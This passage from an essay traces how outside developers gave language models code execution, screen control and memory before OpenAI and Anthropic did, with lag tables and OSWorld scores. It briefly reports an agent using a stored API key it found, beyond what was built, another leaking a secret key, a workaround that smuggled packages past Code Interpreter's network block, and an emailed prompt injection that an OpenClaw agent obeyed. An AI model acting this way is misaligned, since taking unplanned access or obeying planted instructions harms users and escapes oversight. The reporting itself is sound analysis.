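Open Interpreter relied mainly on the user's approval of the code to prevent either outcome. Willison warned that all sorts of things could go wrong for users who did not review the code carefully. The developers were working on a "safe mode" that scanned code for dangerous patterns. Willison thought a sandbox would be much sturdier, but noted that sandboxing Python was still very difficult. By then the program also had an experimental option to run code in Docker, software that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The README had suggested the simpler precaution of running everything on a rented machine such as Google Colab.

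Other outside developers kept the isolation but dropped the other restrictions. On 1 August, *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B* (Tizkova, 2023) announced a plugin from the company E2B that connected ChatGPT to a sandboxed computer in the cloud. The plugin could run any terminal command, use many programming languages and reach the internet. It protected the user's files about as well as OpenAI's design did, but it did not stop code from attacking other people's computers.

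Users also found ways around the limits of the hosted version. Willison's *32 posts tagged “code-interpreter”* recounts that Code Interpreter still could not make outbound network requests in July 2024, but Nico Ritschel managed to install new packages in it. He set up an outside service that split each package into 9.5-megabyte pieces, had ChatGPT fetch the pieces through a permitted channel, and told the model to join and install them. The network block still stopped sandboxed code from contacting other computers directly, but it no longer guaranteed that only approved software ran there.

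OpenAI relaxed the restrictions slowly. Early in 2026 Willison found that ChatGPT's sandbox could run shell commands, install packages and download files. In July he reported that a new mode, ChatGPT Work, gave the sandbox internet access. The sandbox still could not access the user's own files, except in the desktop apps, where the user could choose to allow it.

### Aider and the protection of an undo button

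Aider, an earlier third-party tool, limits the damage in a different way. It is a command-line chat program that edits files in a programmer's existing project. In its standard example, the user opens a file and asks Aider to rewrite a function, and Aider writes the model's changes straight into the file. Ecosyste.ms dates Aider's repository to 9 May 2023, 56 days after GPT-4's release and two months before OpenAI opened Code Interpreter to all paying users.

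The early version of Aider left running code to the user. With the command "/run", a programmer could run the project's tests and show the output to the model, which could then try to fix whatever had failed. Aider sent GPT-4 an outline of the whole project but the full contents of only those files the user had added to the conversation, so the model sometimes had to ask for more.

Aider works with git, which records every change to a project, so the user can inspect each edit the model makes and easily undo a bad one. This takes less attention than approving every piece of code in advance. But git can restore only what it has recorded. It can't recall an email or bring back a deleted photograph from outside the project, so the approach suits a tool that edits code better than one that runs it freely.

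Aider let GPT-4 edit files on the user's machine and use the results of running them, but a person had to start each run. If that is enough to count as a wrapper for code execution, the first-wrapper lag for local execution with GPT-4 is at most 56 days. If the software must run the model's code itself, the earliest dated example here is Bäumer's package of 14 July, which gives a lag of at most 122 days.

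### How far outsiders were ahead

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI's hosted tool worked only within ChatGPT, so programmers couldn't call it from their own software, such as an accounting program. The Code Interpreter API, which Bäumer built on LangChain, let them add the same feature. A program sent it a request and some files, and got back text and files, such as a chart of bitcoin prices. Everything except the model could run on the programmer's own computer. The API had internet access and installed missing packages automatically.

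OpenAI's counterpart, the Assistants API, offered outside software a hosted Code Interpreter in November 2023. Third-party developers were therefore about four months ahead on this feature. OpenAI had said in March that it planned to let API customers use plugins after the trial period, so a programmer in July could expect the lead to be temporary.

The lead was much longer for agents that work on the user's own machine. In *openai/codex*, Willison (2025) reported on 16 April that OpenAI had just released Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal. He thought it looked like OpenAI's version of Claude Code, so Anthropic's agent was already out. Claude Code's launch is usually dated to February 2025.

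| Affordance | Third-party version | First-party version | Outsiders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution in a chat | Code Interpreter API, 14 July 2023 | Code Interpreter, 23 March 2023 | −113 days |
| A code sandbox for other software | Code Interpreter API, 14 July 2023 | Assistants API, November 2023 | About 4 months |
| An agent that runs code on the user's machine | Open Interpreter, 30 August 2023 | Claude Code, February 2025 | About 18 months |
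| The same, for OpenAI's models only | Open Interpreter, 30 August 2023 | Codex CLI, 16 April 2025 | 595 days |

The last row is the fairer comparison for local agents because Open Interpreter ran GPT-4 when it was announced, and Codex CLI is OpenAI's own equivalent. Claude Code was the first such agent from a major developer, but users who wanted one from OpenAI still had to wait for Codex CLI. Starting from Aider's repository instead would lengthen the lead over Codex CLI to 708 days, if a tool that leaves execution to the user counts.

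The 595-day lead probably reflects OpenAI's caution and choice of products more than the speed or technical ability of outside programmers. OpenAI had connected a model to a Python interpreter by March 2023, and running code on the user's machine takes less engineering than keeping it safely in a sandbox. The company chose to accept restrictions that Open Interpreter's developer did not. Better models may also have contributed. In March 2025, Willison noted that Code Interpreter had received few upgrades in two years but became more useful when OpenAI put stronger models into it, and a terminal agent would benefit in the same way.

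Codex CLI ran code on the user's machine, as Open Interpreter had, but with restrictions. OpenAI told the model in its instructions that it was working inside a sandbox, and the tool managed approvals according to a policy. If the affordance is defined as running code with no sandbox at all, Codex CLI's default setup did not fully match what Open Interpreter had offered in 2023, and Open Interpreter's lead did not end in April 2025.

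Open Interpreter has since moved in the same direction. The README reproduced in GitPedia's *Openinterpreter* describes the 2026 version as a fork of Codex, meaning a modified copy of OpenAI's code. It is written in a different language from the original Open Interpreter, is designed for cheaper models, and runs commands inside a sandbox on the user's computer. Volunteers maintain the unrestricted Python program as a separate project.

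## Operating a screen

Running code gives a model access to files and folders, but a lot of software has no commands that code can call. An expenses portal, for example, may offer only forms and buttons. To operate it, a wrapper has to show the model the screen and turn its replies into clicks and keystrokes. Outside programmers published such a wrapper within weeks of being able to send images to GPT-4, about 11 months before Anthropic became the first major developer to release its own. Models did not match people on short desktop tasks until about early 2026.

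### From screenshot to click

Screen control uses a version of the agent loop:

```
history = [instructions, the user's request]
repeat:
    image = take a screenshot
    action = model(history, image)
    if action is "finished": stop
    click, scroll, drag or type as the action specifies
    wait for the screen to settle
    add image and action to history
```

One task in OSWorld, a widely used test of this skill, starts with a picture open in the image editor GIMP. The model has to fill the background layer with green without changing the object layer. The first screenshot shows a list of layers. The model outputs the position of the background layer's name, and the wrapper clicks there. If the click hits the name, the next screenshot shows that layer highlighted, and the model can then choose a colour and find the fill command. The task takes at least six actions, which is the median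 for OSWorld according to the research group Epoch AI.

The model can tell whether a click worked only from the next screenshot. If it has selected the object layer by mistake and doesn't notice, it will paint the object green. A screenshot taken before a menu has opened shows the old screen, so the model may click again and close the menu. Some testers therefore have the wrapper pause for three seconds after every action, which adds about 16 minutes to a run of 318 actions.

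### Why early models missed

For each click, the model has to choose what to press and locate it on the screen. Researchers call the second step grounding. A model can correctly choose "Save" and still give a position beside the button.

The margin for error is small. Suppose a screen is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and the wrapper shrinks the screenshot to 1,280 by 720 before sending it to the model. A button 24 pixels high is then 16 pixels high in the image. A model aiming for the middle of the button will miss if it is off vertically by more than 8 pixels, about 1% of the image's height. The wrapper also has to multiply the model's coordinates by 1.5 before clicking, or the click will land too far up and to the left even when the coordinates are perfect.

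In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) named poor grounding and limited knowledge of how particular programs work as the two main weaknesses of the models they tested.

Wrappers could compensate for a model's poor aim by drawing numbered marks on the screenshot, a method called Set-of-Marks. The wrapper draws a numbered box around each button, link and text box, then sends the marked image to the model. The model answers "click 14", and the wrapper looks up where box 14 is, so the model has to read a number instead of estimating a distance. But the wrapper can number only the elements it finds, and a photograph that needs cropping has no separate elements to mark. On a crowded toolbar, the labels may cover the buttons.

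A wrapper can also use the code underneath the picture. A web page's code lists its links and buttons, and desktop programs often provide an accessibility tree, a structured description of the interface that screen readers for blind people also use. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* lists such trees among the information an agent can receive. The model picks an item such as the "Save" button, and the wrapper gets its position from the program. The model doesn't need to be able to see, so NatBot could operate web pages this way in 2022. The method works poorly when a program's description of its interface is bad or a page's code is too long for the prompt.

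The "New Computer Update" to Open Interpreter, the program for running code locally, let a model write a command to click on certain words or move the mouse to an icon it described. A separate tool then searched the screen for the target. Open Interpreter's *Releases* describes a follow-up in which a model called "point" did this search on the user's own computer. Its developers said "point" could understand simple interfaces with discrete icons, and they planned to look for more general solutions. The same update let the main model send texts and emails through code, without having to find a "Send" button.

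### Dating the sequence

The first-wrapper lag for screen control starts in November 2023, when outside programmers could first send images to GPT-4 through the API. Most accounts date this access to 6 November and place the release of Self-Operating Computer, a program from the start-up OthersideAI that let GPT-4 control a mouse and keyboard, near the end of that month. The release date is less certain, but if it fell in November, the lag was at most 24 days.

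Open Interpreter's update followed within a few months. Its release notes have no exact date but end with a wish for a happy 2024. Anthropic released computer use for Claude in October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI built computer use into GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that can operate applications directly, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 With Native Computer-Use Capabilities*.

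| First-party version | Date | Outsiders' lead, from Self-Operating Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer use | October 2024 | About 11 months |
| OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | About 14 months |
| Computer use built into GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | About 27 months |

Self-Operating Computer ran on GPT-4, so its 14-month lead over Operator is probably the fairest figure. It slightly understates OpenAI's lag, because Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers and could not control the user's desktop. The 27-month figure instead measures how long OpenAI took to stop treating screen control as a separate product.

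The popular open-source project browser-use connects models to web pages mainly through the pages' code. It was released in late 2024, shortly after Anthropic's launch and shortly before OpenAI's. Third-party browser control already existed by then, since NatBot had come out two years earlier.

As with running code on the user's machine, outsiders' long lead may be due more to the developers' caution than to the outsiders' speed. A company selling an agent to the public would be responsible for purchases the agent made by mistake.

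### OSWorld and its first scores

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) dates the first version of OSWorld to April 2024, five months after Self-Operating Computer. The test has 369 tasks. In each, the model gets an instruction and a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, sometimes with a program already open. The applications include a web browser, a spreadsheet, an image editor and a code editor, and about a third of the tasks use more than one. One instruction is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation.

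When the model stops, a script checks only the state of the computer, so an unusual route to the right result still counts as a success. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, usually because the program lacks the requested feature, and the model passes these by reporting that they can't be done.

College students completed 72.36% of the tasks, or about 267, typically taking about two minutes per task. The best model completed 12.24%, or about 45. Because the students were ordinary users and some of their failures probably came from ambiguous instructions and faulty tasks, 72% is far below the limit of what is possible.

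A model can score as low as 12% even if it gets most actions right, because errors build up over a task, as they probably did for AutoGPT. If a task takes six actions and the model can't correct a mistake, a model that gets each action right 70% of the time finishes 12% of tasks. To finish 86%, it needs to get each action right 97.5% of the time.

Scores rose slowly at first. LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind Anthropic's first computer-use release, at 14.9%. Most of the gain came later:

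| Model | Score on OSWorld | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in the first tests | 12.2% | April 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots only | 14.9% | October 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | September 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | March 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | August 2026 |

The Sonnet 4.5 figure comes from gentic.news, a site that tracks agents, and the Fable 5 figure comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results.

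The rows are not strictly comparable because XLANG Lab repaired the test in July 2025, between the second and third rows, and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. According to Epoch AI, the update changed most of the instructions, and the lab altered about another 10% afterwards. Fixing an error that had made a task impossible would raise scores without any improvement in the models. Even after the repairs, Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, including one in which the expected result of a calculation was wrong.

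Epoch AI also found that the test only partly measures screen control. About 15% of tasks need only a command line, and in another 30% a model can replace much of the clicking with scripts. One task is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above. A person would click through the sheet, but a short Python program can fill all the cells at once. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet software for Python during a task, although its wrapper had no tool for running code. Part of the rise since 2024 therefore reflects better programming, but nobody has worked out how much.

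### Longer tasks on OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab released a harder test, *OSWORLD 2.0*. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the original. In one task, the agent has to file an expenses claim by reading the company's policy, filling in an old-fashioned web form, matching receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and copying missing personal details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. A second program plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

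Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The test produces a full-completion rate, which is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints passed. The two can differ widely. If all checkpoints counted equally, an agent that passed 26 out of 27 on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full-completion rate of zero.

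In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. It scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

The agents mostly carried out individual actions well, and misplaced clicks were no longer the main problem. But they forgot constraints, overlooked messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked and skipped the final check. They devoted less than 7% of their effort to recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Some did damage while completing the task. One agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site without noticing that one of the files contained a secret access key.

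OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The closeness of this score to the 72.36% that people achieved on the original test is a coincidence, and doesn't show that Astra has reached the human baseline. Astra's figure is a partial-credit score on the subset of the new tasks that work without internet access, while the human figure is the share of much shorter tasks that people completed in full.

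Even scores on the new test are hard to compare with each other. Steel.dev, which collects them, warns that releases of the test differ in their tasks and grading. The highest partial score on its list is 77.9%, for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading for that run. The same run completed 41.7% of tasks in full. The next-highest completion rate on the list is 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

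The latest results use a further version, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these partial scores on its offline tasks:

| Model | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks, partial score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

Astra scores about 7 points higher here than in OpenAI's own announcement. Both sources use the same model name, so the difference probably comes from the test or how the testers ran it. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, leads Astra by almost 10 points. That lead is large enough to take seriously, though Anthropic published the comparison. OpenAI has since replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it advertises as better at computer use.

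### How long usefulness took

On short tasks, matching the students' 72.36% is a reasonable threshold for usefulness. GPT-5.4 passed it in March 2026, so the usefulness lag was at most about 27 months from Self-Operating Computer's release. Another agent may have passed it slightly sooner. If completing half the tasks is enough, Claude Sonnet 4.5 qualifies, and the lag falls to at most 22 months. Both figures are many times the first-wrapper lag of 24 days or less.

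In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found that leading agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few, and called them "practically unusable" for that reason. Most of the delay came from calling a large model to plan the next step or reflect on the last one. By their standard, an agent that solved half the tasks in 2025 might still have been too slow to be worth using.

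Agents have since become much faster. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, down from 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A person typically needs 1.6 hours, more than twice as long as Astra, although OpenAI simulated its timings and the human figure covers the whole test. Cost was still a problem in mid-2026. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing per task and completed about one task in five, so each completed task cost around $350.

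For work that takes an hour or more, the lag may not have ended. If the threshold is completing half of OSWorld 2.0's tasks in full, even Fable 5.1's 41.7% on modified tasks falls short, which puts the lag at 33 months or more. Fable 5.2 could have reached the threshold in November, but its 89.3% score includes credit for partly completed tasks, so it doesn't show how many were completed in full. Partly completing an expenses claim could save the user some typing, but it could also mean submitting the wrong amount.

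### Better wrappers or better models

Most of the improvement on short tasks seems to have come from the models. Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a category of the official table that excludes accessibility trees and separate tools for running code. It worked from screenshots, which in 2023 was the hardest way to aim clicks. The top entry overall, a third-party system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2%. Its lead over Fable 5 is 4.2 points, or about 15 tasks, while the rise from the first models to Fable 5 was about 74 points. Test repairs account for some of the 74, and the two leading entries may not use the same model, but neither looks big enough to reverse the conclusion.

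Models have become better at locating items on a screen without help from a wrapper. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right element in a screenshot, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra with no tools and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such high accuracy makes numbered marks or a separate pointing program much less necessary.

Model developers now train their models directly on screen work. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership in which OpenAI and Ironclad, a maker of contract-management software, turn real contracting workflows into training tasks. Outside programmers can't train GPT-6 Astra this way.

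Wrappers still made a difference, especially when models were weak. LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 22.0%, compared with 14.9% in the screenshot-only listing. The higher score apparently comes from allowing the model more steps, which a programmer can change in a minute. Help with aiming clicks probably mattered most in the same period, and teams that paired a general model for planning with a specialised one for clicking were working around a real limitation of the general models.

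Changes to the wrapper can still improve results about as much as a new model. In the first OSWorld 2.0 tests, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when it could take one action at a time and 18.2% when it could send several together. Its successor, Opus 4.8, completed 18.5% with single actions. Batching actions therefore closed almost the whole gap between the two models, although the gain amounts to fewer than five tasks and could partly be luck.

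Third-party agents have a mixed record on the longer tasks. Simular, a company that helped create OSWorld 2.0, reports a partial score of 73.0% for its agent Sai, based on checkpoints passed. Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 70.6% in Anthropic's own test and 68.3% in a run by Snorkel AI, which also helped create the benchmark. But Sai completed 28.3% of tasks in full, compared with 31.4% for Opus 5 in Snorkel's run.

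Wrappers may help more with these long tasks than they now do with clicking. An agent that forgets a spending limit after 200 actions could reread it from a file, and a wrapper could block a claim until the model had compared the total with the receipts. Both would require the wrapper to store the right information and retrieve it at the right moment, which was already difficult for AutoGPT in 2023.

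## Memory and continuous running, from vector stores to OpenClaw

Third-party developers published a wrapper with basic memory within three weeks of GPT-4's release, and OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT about ten months later. Agents that run all day without anyone prompting them took longer to catch on. The best known, an open-source personal assistant called OpenClaw, dates from November 2025, although most of its parts were much older.

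### How a wrapper remembers

The simplest memory is a file of notes that the wrapper pastes into every prompt and the model can edit. The model always has the notes, but they take up space in each prompt, so the file has to stay short. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw inserts several such files on every turn and by default truncates any longer than 20,000 characters. One holds operating instructions, another facts about the user, and a third long-term memories. OpenClaw leaves the long-term memories out of group chats, presumably because other people there could get the agent to reveal them.

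When the collection of notes is larger, the wrapper has to search it. The wrapper runs each note through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It saves the notes and their lists in a database called a vector store. When a request comes in, the wrapper turns it into a list in the same way, finds the notes with the most similar lists, and pastes those notes into the prompt.

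Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually no single number has an obvious meaning. This example uses only three, which measure how much a text concerns food, family and work. A user writes "book a restaurant for my father's birthday", which becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0). To score a note, the wrapper multiplies each of the note's numbers by the matching number in the request and adds up the results. If a note about an allergy has the numbers (0.6, 0.8, 0), its score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

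| Saved note | Food, family, work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| We took Mum to an Italian place for her birthday | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 1.00 |
| Dad is allergic to shellfish | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.96 |
| Dad has moved to Leeds | 0, 1, 0 | 0.60 |
| The office canteen closes at two | 0.6, 0, 0.8 | 0.48 |

A keyword search would have found only the note about Mum, because it shares the word "birthday" with the request. The vector store also finds the allergy note, even though the note says "Dad" and the user wrote "father". But the most similar notes are not always the ones the model needs. If the wrapper pastes in only the top two, the model won't get the note about Dad's move to Leeds and may book a table in the wrong city.

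When a conversation grows too long for the prompt, the wrapper has the model summarize the older messages and continues from the summary. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) dates this feature in the Claude apps to 24 November 2025. Summarizing lets a conversation go on almost indefinitely, but the model loses access to any detail the summary left out.

OpenClaw combines the three methods. OpenSkyNet's *Memory*, a copy of OpenClaw's documentation, explains that the model remembers only what it has written to disk. Shortly before condensing a conversation, OpenClaw therefore prompts the model to save anything of lasting value in a file for that day. According to OpenClaw's documentation, this happens when the conversation reaches the size of the model's context window minus two safety margins. With a window of 200,000 tokens and margins of 20,000 and 4,000, for example, OpenClaw would prompt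 the model at 176,000 tokens. A vector search can find the notes later. The method still depends on the model recognising what will matter, so it could easily save the restaurant's name and leave out the allergy.

### Who had memory first

BabyAGI, public from 3 April 2023, kept earlier results in a vector store, and AutoGPT was using stored memories the same spring. Both programs used memory to keep track of a task, and neither was designed to learn about a user over months.

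MemGPT, a system from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, came closer to that. It is usually dated to October 2023. An operating system moves data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. MemGPT applied this idea to a model, with the prompt as the memory and an outside database as the disk, and the model could call functions to move text between them. BabyAGI looked up earlier results before every task, whether or not they would help, while MemGPT let the model decide to search its records or to write down that Dad had moved.

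By most accounts, OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. Anthropic gave Claude memory on Team plans on 11 September 2025 and extended it to free users in March 2026.

| First-party version | Date | Lead from BabyAGI | Lead from MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first test | February 2024 | About 10 months | About 4 months |
| Claude, Team plans | 11 September 2025 | About 29 months | About 23 months |
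| Claude, free users | 2 March 2026 | About 35 months | About 29 months |

The 4-month figure is fairer for OpenAI, because ChatGPT's memory carries facts about a person from one chat to the next, as MemGPT's did. Technical difficulty alone can't explain Anthropic's longer delay, since ChatGPT had shown that the feature worked at scale. Privacy, which a developer of a free script can leave to users, may have been part of the reason. Anthropic introduced incognito chats, which Claude doesn't remember, on the same day as memory. In August 2026 it added a setting that keeps topics such as health and beliefs out of memory unless the user opts in.

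Claude's memory was at first a summary of past chats. On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced the summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation, a design close to MemGPT's from 2023.

### What lets an agent run unattended

An agent with a perfect memory still does nothing until something starts its loop. In OpenClaw, a timer called the heartbeat does this. OpenClaw's documentation for the versions before 2.0 describes a cycle that works roughly like this:

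```
every 30 minutes:
    if the checklist is empty: skip this round
    reply = agent(checklist, memories, conversation)
    if reply means "nothing needs attention": discard it
    otherwise: send reply to the chosen chat app
```

By default, OpenClaw runs the check without sending the result anywhere, so the user has to choose a chat app to receive it. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) suggests using the check to watch an inbox for emails from a child's school. If the agent checks at 8:00 and 8:30 and finds nothing, the user hears nothing. If an email about homework arrives at 8:40, the user gets a Telegram message shortly after 9:00.

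Regular checks can be expensive. OpenClaw's documentation estimates that a check that resends the full conversation uses about 100,000 tokens. At 48 checks a day, that comes to 4.8 million tokens, most of them used by checks that find nothing new. Starting each check with a fresh conversation reduces this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per check, or at most 240,000 a day, but the agent then has only the information in its files.

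The timer is the least original part of OpenClaw. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, a programmer who had earlier built and sold a PDF software company, agreed in an interview that it was "just a cron job", a task run by the scheduler that Unix computers have had for decades. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* records that his first prompt for the timer was "surprise me". The model seldom messaged him as a result, but while he was in hospital for a shoulder operation it sent a message to check whether he was okay.

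The agent also needs a way to reach its user. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that OpenClaw connects to more than twenty messaging services, including WhatsApp, Slack and iMessage. This makes it convenient to use from a phone. But *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agents with OpenClaw as its case study, points out that these channels were designed for people to talk to each other, not to control a machine. Strangers can also write to an inbox. Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, describes a demonstration in which the researcher Matvey Kukuy emailed hidden instructions to an OpenClaw agent, which acted on them immediately.

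Stored passwords and access keys let the agent use other services while its user is away. They can also give it abilities that nobody planned. Steinberger once sent his prototype a voice message, although he had built it only for text and images. The model examined the unlabelled file, identified it as audio and converted it to another format. The speech-recognition program it first chose was not installed, so it used an OpenAI access key it found on the computer to send the recording to OpenAI for transcription, then answered his question. The stored key made transcription what Sharkey and colleagues call a "reachable" capability.

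OpenClaw's users can extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. To save space, the prompt contains only a sentence about each skill. If the user asks the agent to edit a video, the model reads the full instructions for the video skill, which may specify a command-line program to run. ClawHub, the public marketplace for skills, had more than 40,000 entries by April 2026, according to *ASTELD*. Anyone can publish a skill, so installing one means trusting its author with an agent that may have access to email and files. By February Steinberger had arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, to check every skill, though he didn't expect it to catch everything.

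### OpenClaw's first nine months

Steinberger had wanted an AI personal assistant since April 2025. That spring he loaded his WhatsApp messages into GPT-4.1, which could take in a million tokens, and asked it questions such as what made a certain friendship meaningful. The answers moved some of his friends to tears. But he assumed all the AI companies would build such an assistant, so he went on to other projects. By November he was annoyed that it still didn't exist.

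Steinberger built the prototype in an hour. It passed each WhatsApp message to Claude Code and sent the reply back to WhatsApp. Claude Code already had an agent loop and could run commands, so OpenClaw began as a third-party wrapper around a first-party one. Steinberger added image support in a few more hours, then used the program on a trip to Marrakesh to translate and find restaurants.

Willison (2026) traced the history of OpenClaw's instruction page to a first version from 11:23 Central European Time on 24 November 2025. Most accounts, including an earlier one by Willison from February, date the first commit to 25 November. The page called the program Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages, and its heading did not mention automatic replies until the next day. Steinberger renamed the program Clawdis in December, when he also added Telegram, and Clawdbot in early January. Anthropic objected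 that the name was too close to Claude, so the program became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later.

The project drew little attention until 1 January 2026. Around then, Steinberger put his own agent on a public Discord server without a sandbox, relying on an instruction that it listen only to him. People came to watch it work or try to hack it, and popular videos followed. By about the end of January, the project had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub, according to Willison. By 15 February, 83 days after the first commit, it had 196,000 stars, 10,000 commits and 600 contributors.

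That day Steinberger announced that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation and that he was joining OpenAI to build an agent that "even my mum can use". OpenClaw was far from that goal. Earlier that month, he had advised people to wait before installing it if they had to ask what a terminal was.

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026 and took nearly seven weeks. It contained about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted, from 933 contributors. Before that, Rudolph reports, OpenClaw had put out 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days. The new version is easier to install, has a rebuilt browser app, and lets several people share a session or hand it over without losing the agent's context. OpenClaw's newer documentation calls the regular wake-up a "Proactive check", but it still runs every 30 minutes by default.

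### The developers' own versions

OpenAI and Anthropic both offered scheduled tasks before OpenClaw did. ChatGPT's are usually dated to January 2025, and Anthropic added recurring tasks to its Claude browser extension on 24 November, the day of OpenClaw's first commit. Neither product was a general assistant with access to the user's own computer and chat apps.

Anthropic built something similar in stages. In January 2026 it released a preview of Cowork, which lets Claude work on files on the user's computer from inside an isolated virtual machine. The table shows how long after OpenClaw's first commit Anthropic made its later additions.

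| Anthropic's addition | Date | Days after OpenClaw's first commit |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tasks in Cowork | 25 February 2026 | 93 |
| A lasting thread for giving Cowork tasks by phone | 17 March 2026 | 113 |
| Delegating tasks to Claude in Slack | 23 June 2026 | 211 |
| Cowork tasks that run with the user's computer off | 7 July 2026 | 225 |

These figures are only rough measures of the outsiders' lead. They are too long for features that OpenClaw added after its launch, and they may be too short because a less famous assistant may have come earlier. Even so, Anthropic took three to eight months to match most of what OpenClaw offered, far less than Open Interpreter's 595-day lead over OpenAI.

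Anthropic released Cowork about two weeks before OpenClaw became popular in late January, so it was probably already working on some of these features. The shorter lead therefore doesn't show that outsiders forced the company to act.

### A new model or old parts?

OpenClaw's lag ranges from zero to more than two years, depending on whether it was a quick response to a new model or a late combination of old parts.

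The case for a new model rests on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) considers that month a turning point for AI-assisted programming and quotes Willison's remark that the models had crossed an "invisible capability line". Willison has also quoted the view that coding agents "basically didn't work before December".

But OpenClaw seems to have come before Opus 4.5, if only by hours. Its earliest recorded commit was at 2:23 a.m. San Francisco time, and Anthropic, which is based there, is unlikely to have announced a model at that hour. Unless Steinberger had early access, which he doesn't mention, Opus 4.5 can't have been the reason he started.

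Steinberger himself gives more credit to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5. His *What Changed Since May* calls it "the real unlock" for producing software quickly. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about three and a half months before OpenClaw, and he needed a few weeks to appreciate it. Earlier models had repeatedly failed to rewrite part of one of his previous projects in another programming language. By late 2025, OpenAI's coding agent could do it from a two-sentence prompt in a little over five hours.

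GPT-5 and its successors helped Steinberger write OpenClaw. He built most of it with OpenAI's agent, often running four to ten copies at once, and made about 6,600 commits in January. He doubted that he could have produced so much even a few months earlier. This speed helps explain how the prototype became a large program by February, but the prototype itself took only an hour and did not need a breakthrough in coding speed.

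Opus mattered more for running the agent. Steinberger ran his own assistant on it and thought the assistant would not be "half as fun" on GPT-5. Opus 4.5 was also available throughout January, when most users first tried the program, so it may well have contributed to OpenClaw's popularity without having caused its creation.

The other explanation is that OpenClaw's parts had existed since 2023 and nobody had put them together properly. Steinberger partly agrees: when critics called the project glue between existing programs, he replied that rearranging things and adding a few ideas is sometimes all the magic it takes. AutoGPT had a loop and BabyAGI had a vector store by April 2023, and Open Interpreter could run code on the user's machine by August. OpenClaw came 817 days after Open Interpreter's announcement.

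That figure exaggerates the delay, because the components available in 2023 were much weaker. The standard GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens. An OpenClaw notes file at the 20,000-character limit is around 5,000 tokens, so two full files would not have fitted in the prompt. Cost was another obstacle. At GPT-4's 2023 price of 3 cents per thousand input tokens, even the cheaper kind of check, which uses 5,000 tokens, would have cost 15 cents. Running it every half hour would have cost $7.20 a day, or about $216 a month, before the agent did any work.

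The models available in 2023 were also less capable. Handling the voice message took several steps and a change of plan when the speech program turned out to be missing. AutoGPT with GPT-4 failed nearly all the GAIA questions that needed more than about five steps. A programmer could have connected GPT-4 to WhatsApp and a timer in the summer of 2023, and some probably did, but it would have made a poor assistant.

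| Starting point | Date | Time to OpenClaw's first commit |
|---|---|---|
| Open Interpreter | 30 August 2023 | 817 days |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | About 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Probably minus a few hours |

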